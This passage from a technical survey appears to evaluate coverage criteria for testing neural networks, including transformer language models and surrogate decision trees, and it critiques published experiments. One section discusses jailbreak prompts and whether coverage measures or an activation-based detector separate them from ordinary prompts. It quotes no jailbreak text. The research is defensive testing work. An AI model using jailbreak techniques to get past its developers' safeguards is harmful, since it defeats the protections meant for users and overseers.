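Adversarial examples are a poor way to judge coverage criteria because they are easy to find. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short exploratory paper, reports that they occur throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, whereas natural inputs are very sparse there. A program that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find many in any region it searches, whether or not its test suite has high coverage. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* notes that this work used only two datasets, and summarises the finding as suggesting that searching for adversarial examples may reveal more errors than coverage does.

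### Why the suites must be the same size

Adding a test to a suite can't lower the suite's score on a criterion that counts covered units, or the number of failures found. Both numbers therefore tend to rise with the size of the suite, so they would be correlated even if the criterion were useless.

Some of the early evidence for coverage doesn't account for test set size. Researchers added adversarial images to an ordinary test set, saw coverage rise and took this as a sign that the criterion responds to errors. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* repeated this experiment on LeNet-5 with a control. Multisection coverage was 61.53% for 5,000 MNIST images. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 65.87%, but adding 5,000 ordinary ones raised it to 68.77%. Kim, Feldt and Yoo also compared a test set with a larger one, so the increase they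 found in surprise coverage needs the same control.

### Suites of equal size

The same study then compared suites of equal size on ten combinations of dataset and network, including some for speech, text and driving. For each combination, it built 500 suites of 800 inputs and varied the share of inputs that the network got wrong from 0% to 70%. It measured the rank correlation between this share and coverage, which is 1 if both rank the suites in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

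Two further experiments looked at classes. One kept the share of errors at 50% and varied how many classes the suite contained. The other repeated the error experiment with inputs from only a tenth of the classes, which on MNIST means a single digit. These are the correlations for LeNet-5 on MNIST with one of the four attacks used to produce errors:

| Criterion | Share of errors, all digits | Number of digits in the suite | Share of errors, one digit |
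|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Top-k coverage | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Multisection coverage | −0.94 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Boundary coverage | −0.30 | 0.75 | −0.43 |
| Strong activation coverage | −0.37 | 0.81 | −0.43 |
| Importance-driven coverage | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Surprise coverage (distance) | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.99 |

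(Importance-driven coverage selects the neurons that matter most for decisions, groups each one's activations into clusters and counts combinations of clusters.)

When the suites contain all ten digits, none of the first six criteria is a useful guide to errors. Multisection coverage even ranks the suites in nearly reverse order, with higher coverage for those with fewer errors. The study's explanation is that erroneous inputs cluster in the sections near the ends of each neuron's range and leave the others empty. A smaller experiment with sign-sign coverage on VGG16 also found a negative correlation (−0.54).

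Four of the six do much better when the suite contains only one digit. If the network misreads a 4 as a 9, the image probably activates neurons that usually respond to nines. A suite that already contains nines has covered those neurons, so the image doesn't raise coverage, but it does in a suite of fours. The study therefore recommends generating tests one class at a time. This advice doesn't suit every criterion and network, since multisection coverage on VGG16 had correlations between −0.53 and −0.85 even with a single class.

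Surprise coverage has by far the best results in the table, but most of the misclassified inputs in these suites must be adversarial. LeNet-5 misclassifies only about 128 of the 10,000 ordinary test images, so the study added adversarial images to have enough errors. The correctly classified inputs were all ordinary images. The correlation therefore mainly shows that surprise coverage rises with the share of adversarial images, as expected of a measure that detects them well.

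The results for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, suggest that surprise is less reliable for ordinary mispredictions. The CIFAR-100 network gets about 30% of the ordinary test images wrong, so these mispredictions make up more of the pool. Distance-based surprise coverage correlated negatively with errors for all four attacks, between −0.26 and −0.60, although the correlation for the likelihood-based version stayed positive, between 0.51 and 0.81. The correlation also depends on the upper bound the tester chooses. On a CIFAR-10 network, it fell steadily as the study lowered the bound and excluded more of the most surprising inputs.

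The other criteria sometimes correlated well with errors outside image classification. For a text classifier, the correlation was 0.80 for multisection coverage and 0.84 for importance-driven coverage. For a driving network, all six non-surprise criteria had correlations between 0.65 and 0.81 when the errors came from hiding patches of the image. But when the errors came from changes in lighting, neuron coverage on the same network had a correlation of −0.76. A tester would therefore have to know what kind of error to expect before knowing whether high coverage was a good sign.

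*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) was less favourable. It measured the correlation between seven criteria, including both kinds of surprise coverage, and the number of faults revealed, using six combinations of model and dataset and five suite sizes (210 configurations in total). Significant positive correlations were rare, and no criterion had them consistently.

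### Guiding a search by coverage

Coverage might still help a program find new tests, even if it ranks finished test suites poorly. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by modifying two standard adversarial attacks. They added a regulariser, an extra term in the objective that penalises uneven activation within a layer. This pushes all the neurons in the layer towards the same activation level, so it can activate inactive ones.

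They varied the weight of this term and other settings on eight networks and produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each. At a threshold of 0.2, neuron coverage was on average 17% higher than for the original images, in relative terms. They then computed 64 correlations between neuron coverage and each of three properties:

| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
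|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of the predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer detected defects, but their results look more like an inconsistent relation than a harmful one. Only 10 of the 33 negative correlations are below −0.3, and some are as small as −0.04. Eight of the positive correlations are above 0.3, and ResNet56 had correlations above 0.5 in five of its eight settings.

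The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the regulariser to 35% at its highest weight. But adding any second objective may make a search less successful at its first. Neither this experiment nor DeepXplore's test of its coverage term included a control in which the search had an irrelevant extra objective.

The evidence on naturalness is stronger. Harel-Canada and colleagues used two automatic measures, including the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger when images differ more from real ones. They found no strong correlation between higher coverage and a smaller distance. In one pair of suites, coverage rose from 29% to 33% while the distance rose from 0.10 to 2.96, and the second suite was visibly noisier. They also ran DeepXplore and DeepTest and found that many driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as labels. A tool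 that counts these as failures overstates what it has found, because a blank image doesn't show which way to steer.

Raising coverage can also push the predictions towards one class. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them until neuron coverage was about 40% higher in relative terms. The network then classified 45% of the images as 8. Eights activate more neurons than other digits do, so making images look like eights to the network is an easy way to raise the score. (The evenness score they report for this suite is 0.26, but giving one of ten classes 45% of the predictions implies a score of at least about 0.3, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

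Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared the coverage-driven fuzzer DeepHunter with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes pixels in the direction that increases the network's error. PGD found more failures. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed this with a larger network, satellite images and a single-step attack that needs less computation. The difference between coverage-driven and gradient-based tests was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

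This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. PGD uses gradients to search directly for errors, while DeepHunter alters images at random and uses coverage to choose among them. A fairer test would compare DeepHunter with and without coverage feedback. Yuan and colleagues' experiment with NLC came closer to this, and its guided search found nearly twice as many errors as unguided alteration. The two methods differed in more than coverage, but the result is good evidence that some kinds of activation feedback can help find errors.

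Yang and colleagues found one point in favour of coverage-driven tests, which seem to reveal different failures from gradient attacks. Retraining a network to resist gradient attacks lowered its accuracy on DeepHunter's tests (p = 0.024). The retraining still didn't protect the network when they removed DeepHunter's rotations and blurring, which gradient attacks can't produce, and kept only contrast, brightness, noise and pixel changes. They infer that the two methods uncover different defects. However, the alterations may be responsible rather than the coverage guidance, because brightening a whole picture is very different from changing each pixel to suit an attack. Unguided random brightening might find the same failures.

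*DeepHunter* (2018) also reports using the tests to compare versions of a network. Its developers generated tests on one version and ran them on two others whose relative quality was already known. The accuracies mostly put the two versions in the right order, although tests from some criteria separated them more clearly than tests from others.

### Retraining on the tests

Yan and colleagues also studied whether coverage-driven tests help to improve a network. According to Yang and colleagues, Yan's team divided the training data into parts, altered the images in each part and kept the misclassified images that raised coverage. They added these images to the training data one part at a time, producing a series of growing training sets, each with at least as much coverage as the last. They then retrained the original network on each set and measured its quality in several ways, mostly through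 its behaviour on adversarial examples.

No quality measure improved steadily as coverage rose. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result. As a more direct test, they retrained one set of networks on misclassified images that raised coverage and another set on misclassified images that didn't. None of 11 quality measures differed significantly between the two sets (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). Several of the p-values are identical, which suggests that the rank test had few data points, so it may have missed a moderate benefit. Retraining on either coverage-driven or gradient-based generated tests also lowered accuracy on ordinary images (p = 0.002).

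Byun and colleagues used each of several criteria to choose 1,000 inputs, then retrained networks on them. On MNIST, the best and worst selections, including random selection, led to scores within 0.8 percentage points of each other for every network. However, the networks already scored about 99%, so there was little room for a difference.

A developer can also skip the tests and raise coverage during training. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, rewarded networks for spreading each neuron's activations evenly over its range. These are the resulting accuracies under a PGD attack:

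| Training method | SVHN (house numbers) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24% | 7% | 13% |
| Ordinary, with the coverage reward | 47% | 18% | 28% |
| On PGD examples | 88% | 91% | 71% |
| On PGD examples that also raise coverage | 65% | 54% | 34% |

Rewarding coverage during training about doubled accuracy compared with ordinary training, and it helped more than training on random noise. Training on adversarial examples was far more effective, but the defence was weaker when those examples were also designed to raise coverage. Piat and colleagues conclude that coverage acts as a mild regulariser but isn't a relevant measure of robustness. Oddly, the reward made networks less accurate on images altered only to raise coverage. On SVHN, accuracy on these images fell from 92% to 76%.

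High coverage is also not a reliable sign of a good network. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with two measures of robustness. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the other. The only positive correlation was a weak one, for strong activation coverage on CIFAR-10. Most of the coverage criteria were correlated with one another, so agreement between two of them is little evidence of robustness. Guo and colleagues cite a study that found only weak correlations between coverage and fairness.

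### Covering the space of inputs

A tester can also measure how well a suite covers the possible inputs, without looking inside the network. This is hard for images because a criterion based on pixels would have far too many combinations, nearly all of which look like noise. Byun and colleagues solve this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress each image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them, with similar images getting similar numbers.

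If the autoencoder uses d numbers and the tester divides the range of each into k sections, there are k^d combinations. Manifold combination coverage is the share of these that the suite reaches:

MCC(T) = (number of combinations that T reaches) / k^d

Byun and colleagues place the section boundaries so that each section of a number's range contains an equal share of the training images, so the boundaries are not evenly spaced. With d = 7 and k = 5, there are 78,125 combinations.

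The score doesn't depend on the network under test, so it stays valid when developers retrain or redesign the network. Neuron coverage does depend on the network, including its activation function. Byun and colleagues point out that a sigmoid neuron always outputs a number above zero, so with a threshold of 0, a single input covers every neuron in a sigmoid network. Tanh neurons can output negative numbers, so a tanh network will score lower on the same input, even if it performs equally well.

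To compare the criteria, Byun and colleagues went through a large pool of images in random order and kept those that raised coverage, up to 10,000. The pool contained new and corrupted images rather than adversarial ones, so the failures are closer to what a deployed network would meet. The table shows the share of failures, with a range for the three networks tested on each task:

| Selection method | MNIST | Steering a car |
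|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% to 12% | 16% to 17% |
| Manifold combination coverage | 7% to 8% | 31% to 65% |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 15% to 27% | not applicable |
| Uncertainty of the network's output | 31% to 41% | 56% to 78% |

Manifold coverage found two to four times as many failures as random selection on the driving task, but about a third fewer on MNIST. Surprise coverage did well on MNIST, and this result is better evidence for the criterion than its correlation with adversarial images. Byun and colleagues report that no criterion based only on the network's structure was meaningfully better than random selection on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

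Ranking inputs by uncertainty found the most failures on all nine networks. Adding a coverage criterion to the ranking reduced the number every time, because the tester then skipped uncertain inputs that added no coverage. Some of those inputs may have exposed the same fault, so finding fewer failures doesn't necessarily mean finding fewer distinct faults.

Manifold coverage has a clearer advantage when the suite should also represent the expected inputs. On the driving task, the steering angles in its suites matched those in the training data much better than those in random suites did. The closer match is useful to testers who want to estimate performance as well as find failures, provided that the training data resemble what the car will encounter.

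### Why a neuron isn't like a line of code

Code coverage relies on the fact that a test can't reveal a bug in a line that it doesn't run, though running the line may not be enough. Even so, code coverage is an imperfect guide. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* cites research on Java programs in which the correlation between coverage and test effectiveness was only low to moderate once suite size was fixed.

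A test can even reveal a fault in a neuron without activating it. Every neuron calculates its output for every input, and "inactive" only means that the output is low. Suppose training had gone wrong in the example network and h2 was ReLU(x2 − 0.9) instead of ReLU(x2 − 0.5). The input (0.85, 0.85) should raise a flag, but h1 is 0.35 and h2 is 0, so the network computes −0.25 and doesn't raise one. This test reveals the fault because h2 doesn't activate. Neuron coverage doesn't count h2 as covered by this test, but does count it as covered by (0, 1), which activates h2 and produces the right answer despite the fault.

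Whether an activation is harmful can also depend on the other activations. In the original example network, h2 is 0.4 on both (0.2, 0.9) and (0.65, 0.9). On the first input, h1 is 0 and the network correctly does not flag it. On the second, h1 is 0.15 and the output score is −0.05, so the network fails to flag an input that the owners want flagged. If a suite already contains the first input, adding the second does not increase its coverage of h2.

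Harel-Canada and colleagues raise a similar objection. They cite visualisation research that found a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, so activating it doesn't test any single concept. Neurons that each detected only one concept wouldn't solve the problem. If one detected vehicles and another stop signs, a single picture with both would cover them, and the suite wouldn't need a picture of a stop sign on an empty road.

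A more modest claim for coverage is that a low score indicates that a test suite is too uniform. There is good evidence for this at the level of classes. In the study of suites of equal size, neuron coverage had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the number of classes in all 24 image settings. But a tester can count classes without recording any activations. Coverage would be more useful if it revealed gaps within a class or between similar classes, and the evidence for that is weaker. In Huang and colleagues' selection experiment, selecting tests by neuron coverage found fewer kinds of confusion between classes than selecting them at random.

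The tester also has to be able to find an input that covers what the suite missed. An unexecuted line of code usually gives some idea of which test to write, but Byun and colleagues question what a developer should do about an uncovered neuron. Manifold coverage is more helpful because the autoencoder can turn a missing combination into an image. They demonstrated this by leaving all the 2s and 6s out of a small MNIST suite. Some of the uncovered combinations decoded to 2s and 6s, and another decoded to a 0 in a style the suite didn't contain.

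## Coverage criteria applied to transformer language models

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers, which assign one label to each image. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, where several attention heads pass information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, where ordinary neurons process each token separately.

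### One activation per token

A transformer applies the same neurons to every token, so a 200-token prompt gives each neuron 200 activations. The tester has to pool these into one number, as with the grid of activations from a convolutional filter.

Suppose a language model contains the example network's two hidden neurons and applies them to a prompt of three tokens:

| | h1 | h2 | Neuron coverage, t = 0.25 |
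|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.4 | 0 | |
| Second token | 0 | 0.3 | |
| Third token | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.4 | 0.3 | 100% |
| Mean over tokens | 0.17 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Last token only | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

A prompt containing only the first token would score 50% under all three pooling rules. Adding two tokens raises the score to 100% under the maximum and lowers it to 0% under the other two rules.

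In models that generate text, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Adding words to the end of a prompt leaves the earlier activations unchanged, so a neuron's maximum activation across the prompt can't fall. If a neuron exceeds its threshold on 1% of tokens, independently for each token, a 20-token prompt has an 18% chance of covering it and a 200-token prompt has an 87% chance. A tester could therefore raise the coverage score by padding the prompts.

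Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, take the mean over all tokens, which they say reduces noise and gives a stable summary of the text. However, a strong activation on one word of a long text hardly affects the mean. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, mainly use the last token of the prompt, because it is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt.

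A language model generates its answer one token at a time and computes new activations at every step, so the tester must also decide which steps count toward coverage.

### New units in LeCov

Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, propose nine criteria for language models. Three of them count neurons over the steps of an answer. The simplest, instant hyperactive neuron coverage, is

IHNC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x, s) > h for at least one x in T and one step s}| / |N|

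where out(n, x, s) is the activation of neuron n at step s and h is the threshold. This is the same as taking the maximum over steps, so longer answers tend to score higher. A stricter version counts a neuron only if it exceeds the threshold at more than r steps of the same answer. If the three tokens above were an answer, the instant score would be 100%, and the stricter score with r = 1 would be 0%, because each neuron exceeds the threshold only once. The third criterion applies top-k neuron coverage at every step.

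Four more criteria use attention heads as units. A head outputs a list of numbers, which Xie and colleagues summarise by its mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the numbers are) or kurtosis (how much extreme values dominate). They then apply multisection coverage to each statistic. None of these statistics depends on the order of the numbers, so the outputs (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) count as the same, although later layers may respond to them quite differently.

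The last two criteria divide the model's uncertainty about the next token and the likelihood of its output. A tester can compute both from the output probabilities, without activations.

Xie and colleagues tested whether the criteria respond to variety in the prompts. They generated suites of 1,000 prompts from questions in one, two, three or all categories of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On LLaMA2-7B, instant coverage rose from 90.8% with one category to 99.6% with all of them, and top-k coverage rose from 18.8% to 32.1%. Coverage in image networks is similarly linked to the number of classes.

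### Criteria that cost too much

Ren and colleagues compared how much computation existing criteria need before choosing which to test. They ruled out on/off combinations of neurons and full path coverage because the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the combination or the length of the path. Sign-sign coverage compares every pair of tests, and a suite of 5,000 tests has about 12.5 million pairs. Neuron path coverage needs a relevance calculation that they think is often impractical in testing. NLC is less demanding, but its covariance matrix for one layer of 4,096 neurons has 16.8 million entries.

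Multisection, boundary and surprise coverage need activations from the training data, which for LLaMA 3.1 was more than 15 trillion tokens. Zhou and colleagues used 5.2 terabytes to store the activations for just 8,000 prompts (about 650 megabytes each), and excluded all three kinds of criteria.

Ren and colleagues did test multisection and boundary coverage. They fine-tuned each model for a single task, so they didn't need the original training corpus. They appear to have set the activation ranges from a sample of a few thousand texts, and this probably affects the scores. On Llama-2, 5,000 ordinary test texts reached 45% of the regions outside the recorded ranges, which suggests that the sample missed much of the models' normal behaviour.

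### Errors compared with noise

Ren and colleagues list six model families:

| Model | Parameters | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 12 million | reads text |
| BERT | 110 million | reads text |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | reads text |
| T5 | 220 million | reads a text, then generates another |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | generates text |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | generates text |

Four of the tasks were classification: sorting news by topic, judging whether a review is positive, deciding whether two questions mean the same, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarisation.

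The 11 settings were neuron coverage at three thresholds, multisection coverage with three section counts, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, causal coverage, and NLC with and without its rule of updating only on increases. Most results cover three models or model types, which makes 33 configurations.

Ren and colleagues asked whether coverage responds to errors, the variety of the texts, and the balance of classes, and whether it helps a program generate better tests.

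For the first question, they took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. In the erroneous set, an attack program changed characters or words until the model's answer changed. In the noisy set, similar changes left the answer the same. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" in a question left the answer unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it.

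Without the noisy set, the results would look good for coverage. Adding one group of erroneous texts raised Llama-2's boundary coverage from 45.0% to 67.5%. But any 5,000 additional texts can raise coverage, and misspelled texts are unusual even when the model handles them correctly. The noisy set controls for both effects, because it has the same size and comes from the same originals by similar alterations. These are the increases for the text-generating models, in percentage points:

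| Criterion | Adding noisy texts | Adding erroneous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Nearly all of the increase in boundary coverage also occurs with harmless noise. Averaged over the 33 configurations, erroneous texts added only 0.32% more coverage than noisy ones, according to the paper's abstract. The results section gives 0.28%, and the increases in the paper's table average 0.23 percentage points. Most of the differences are probably real, since 16 of 26 significance tests gave p-values below 0.05, but they are too small to be much help in judging whether a test suite contains errors.

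Neuron coverage with a high threshold is a partial exception, because its increase more than doubled with erroneous texts. But the errors themselves might not explain this. An attack continues until the answer changes, so it may alter a text more than random noise does, and the experiment doesn't match the two sets by the number of changes.

Averaging activations over the whole text may also have hidden a stronger signal. If an error depends on how the model processes one misspelled word, the mean dilutes the activations at that word. The experiment shows that coverage of averaged activations is barely sensitive to errors, but activations at single tokens could be more informative.

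### Variety and class balance

To test whether coverage responds to variety, Ren and colleagues repeated Yuan and colleagues' comparison of original inputs with noisy copies, this time on text. They used two sets of copies, one as large as the original set and one larger. They expected the originals to have the highest coverage, followed by the larger set of copies and then the smaller one.

They report the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations for classification. One of the 26 is a mistake, since the originals scored 0.479 and the larger set of copies 0.481, so the correct number is 25. (For classification and generation together, they give 44 of 56, but their tables contain only 55 cases.)

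Boundary, strong activation and causal coverage were, as expected, always highest for the originals and lowest for the smaller set of copies. On Llama-2, boundary coverage was 45.0% for the originals, 36.2% for the larger set of copies and 26.3% for the smaller one. Multisection coverage gave the expected order in 8 of 9 cases, although it had ranked noisy copies above the originals in the image experiment. The results possibly differ because image noise changes every pixel, whereas changing a word or two barely alters an average over the whole text.

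NLC did worst, even though its inventors had designed the test. Its plain version always ranked the originals first by a wide margin. Its failures came from how it ranked the two sets of copies, and it's not obvious that a few thousand extra variations on the same texts make a suite more diverse.

The test of class balance used three test suites: 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. For Llama-2, doubling the texts from one class raised boundary coverage only from 31.3% to 32.7%, while the two-class suite reached 45.0%. Two of the three exceptions occurred because neuron coverage on BERT was already close to 100%, and the other occurred because NLC depends on the order of the inputs.

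Coverage is therefore a reasonable measure of simple variety in text, as it is for images. It would be most useful for unlabelled text, where repetitive prompts are harder to spot and a tester can't count the classes.

### Guiding the search for failures

For the fourth question, Ren and colleagues started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions kept a new text for further changes if it raised coverage. These are the results for classification:

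| Search | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Time for coverage guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | none |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The abstract says that coverage guidance increased the production of adversarial texts by 4.56%, and the introduction says 3.35%. The results support the first figure, but only as a percentage-point increase, from 15.89% to 20.45%, and only when all three criteria are used together. That combination found 29% more adversarial texts, while neuron coverage alone added only 0.15 percentage points. The 3.35% figure doesn't match any difference in the results and may be left over from an earlier draft.

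On translation and summarisation, Ren and colleagues measured how much the changes lowered BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.11% with random changes and by 10.65% with changes guided by all three criteria. The combined guidance took over two hours.

Some of this benefit may come from how the search reuses texts. A guided search can store altered texts in a pool and alter them again, so the changes accumulate. With three criteria, a text has three chances to qualify for the pool, so more altered texts enter it. Ren and colleagues don't say whether their random baseline also reused its own outputs. A better control would admit altered texts to the pool at random.

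Xie and colleagues used such a control with their own criteria. When they tested LLaMA2-7B on a set of factual questions, 86% of the tests caused a failure if the search used instant neuron coverage to choose which prompts to keep, compared with 60% if it chose at random. This is the best evidence here that activation feedback can guide a search on a language model.

It has weaknesses, though. The program deleted, inserted and swapped words at random. Ren and colleagues avoided swaps because they can change a sentence's meaning, and if a change garbles the question, a wrong answer isn't necessarily a fault. A second model judged whether the answers were truthful, so its mistakes affect the count. Instant coverage had already exceeded 90% in the variety experiment, which left few neurons to cover, so it's unclear why this criterion should be the best guide.

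The nine criteria were less consistent at picking existing prompts that were likely to cause failures. The best criterion changed with the model and the dataset, so a tester wouldn't know in advance which to use.

### Jailbreak prompts and concept directions

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Zhou and colleagues tested whether coverage distinguishes jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, using four models that ranged from OPT with 125 million parameters to Gemma-2 with 27 billion. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and added either 500 paraphrases or 500 jailbreaks. In the attention layers, neuron coverage rose by an average of 3.2% of its original value with paraphrases and 15.2% with jailbreaks. The number of top-k patterns rose by 33% in both cases, because almost every prompt had its own pattern.

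The difference in neuron coverage also appeared in the two models without safety training, so it can't come only from prompts getting past a trained refusal. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates and instructions in jailbreak prompts may contribute. Their experiment did not include harmless requests in the same templates, which would be the equivalent of Ren and colleagues' noisy texts. The same objection applies to the detector they built from activations, which separated ordinary prompts from jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 93.6%.

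Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to remove irrelevant activity before measuring coverage. They argue that any change in a prompt's meaning changes neuron activations, whether or not it matters for safety. Their method runs a small calibration set of harmful prompts through the model and finds the directions in which the activations of a chosen layer vary most. The score of a new prompt x on direction j is

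f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − m)

where h(x) is the prompt's activation trace, m is the average trace of the calibration set, and v_j is the direction. With an average of (0.2, 0.2) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), a prompt with the trace (0.4, 0.3) scores 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. Six criteria then measure how well a suite covers single directions and combinations of them.

Wei and colleagues report that coverage under these criteria increases with effective jailbreak suites and hardly changes with paraphrases or harmless prompts, whereas neuron-based criteria do not make this distinction. They designed the criteria to have these properties, so tests by other researchers would be more convincing. The directions depend on the calibration set. They may partly reflect topic or writing style, and a type of harm missing from the set may have no direction of its own.

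### Distance from current frontier systems

All of these methods except LeCov's two uncertainty criteria need the model's activations. Anyone can record activations for a model with published weights, but not for a commercial service that returns only text. For most frontier systems, only the developer or an evaluator with special access could measure coverage.

The models in these experiments are also small by current standards. The largest has 27 billion parameters, while Wei and colleagues describe modern language models as having hundreds of billions. Ren and colleagues found similar results in models with 110 million to 7 billion parameters, but they fine-tuned each model for one narrow task. A general assistant has no fixed list of classes to balance, and it can write answers thousands of tokens long, which makes the choice of pooling rule matter more. Ren and colleagues expect that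 testers of very large models will have to measure only a representative part of the activations, but they do not specify how to choose it.

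## Surrogate models trained to imitate a network's outputs

Training a surrogate to imitate a network takes only the network's inputs and outputs, so people can do it for a commercial model even if they can't record its activations. Most of these surrogates treat the network as a black box, unlike surrogates built from its internal states.

### Building a surrogate

The basic procedure has five steps:

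1. Choose a type of model that people can read, such as a small decision tree, a list of rules or a weighted sum.
2. Collect inputs or generate new ones.
3. Run the network on them and use its outputs as labels. The correct answers play no part.
4. Fit the surrogate to these labels.
5. Measure fidelity on fresh inputs.

For a network f and a surrogate g that both sort inputs into classes,

fidelity(g) = (number of fresh inputs x with g(x) = f(x)) / (number of fresh inputs)

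If the outputs are numbers, a common measure is

R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between f and g) / (variance of f)

R² is 1 if the outputs match exactly, and 0 if the surrogate does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

A surrogate model's type limits its fidelity. The weighted-sum rule "flag if x1 + x2 is above 1.6" matches the example network perfectly. A decision tree usually tests one input at a time, so its boundaries run parallel to the sides of the input square and can only approximate the network's diagonal boundary.

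A tree might flag an input only when x1 and x2 both exceed 0.8. The flagged region is then a square with an area of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which covers half of the network's triangle. The two models disagree on the other half, which is 4% of all inputs, so the tree has 96% fidelity. With six questions, a tree can approximate the diagonal by a staircase of three steps, which covers three quarters of the triangle and raises fidelity to 98%.

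### The same surrogate on different inputs

A fidelity of 96% sounds good for a tree that misses half of the flagged region. But recall that a tree that never flags anything already scores 92%. Both scores change with the inputs used to measure them:

| Test inputs | Tree with both above 0.8 | Tree that never flags |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the whole square | 96% | 92% |
| Only the quarter where x1 and x2 exceed 0.5 | 84% | 68% |
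| Half flagged by the network, half not | 75% | 50% |
| Only inputs that the network flags | 50% | 0% |
| x1 and x2 always equal | 100% | 80% |

If the network flags a share p of the test inputs, and the flagged inputs are spread evenly over the triangle, the first tree has a fidelity of 1 − p/2 and the second has a fidelity of 1 − p. When the network flags one input in 1,000, the trees score 99.95% and 99.9%, a difference that is easy to overlook.

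The F1 score is more informative when one class is rare. It combines precision, the share of the surrogate's flags that the network also raises, with recall, the share of the network's flags that the surrogate reproduces:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On evenly spread inputs, the first tree has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. The tree that never flags has an F1 of 0.

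The surrogate's score also depends on which of the network's outputs it imitates. The best linear fit to the example network's output score over the whole square is 0.5 × x1 + 0.5 × x2 − 0.85. Its R² is only 0.80, yet on 96.5% of inputs it agrees with the network on whether to raise a flag.

### TREPAN

Tree surrogates go back to TREPAN, an algorithm Craven and Shavlik presented in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. An ordinary tree-building algorithm divides its training examples at every question, so it has very few examples for choosing the questions near the bottom. TREPAN adds new inputs labeled by the network, so that it has at least 1,000 inputs that would reach a given point in the tree before it chooses the question there. It generates each new input by drawing every feature at random from a model of that feature's values in the training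 data, within the limits set by the earlier questions.

TREPAN expands the part of the tree where fidelity has the most room to improve:

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at node n. Suppose the first question for the example network is whether x1 exceeds 0.8. 20% of inputs reach the "yes" side, and the network flags 30% of those, so answering "no flag" there gives a priority of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The other 80% reach the "no" side, where the network flags 2.5%, so the same answer gives a priority of 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02. TREPAN would expand the "yes" side next because its priority is higher.

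TREPAN's questions can combine several conditions in the form "at least m of these n". The question "at least 2 of: x1 > 0.8, x2 > 0.8" expresses the whole 96% tree in one node. TREPAN stops expanding a node when it has strong statistical evidence that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same answer. It stops growing the tree at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

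They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree from the correct labels:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
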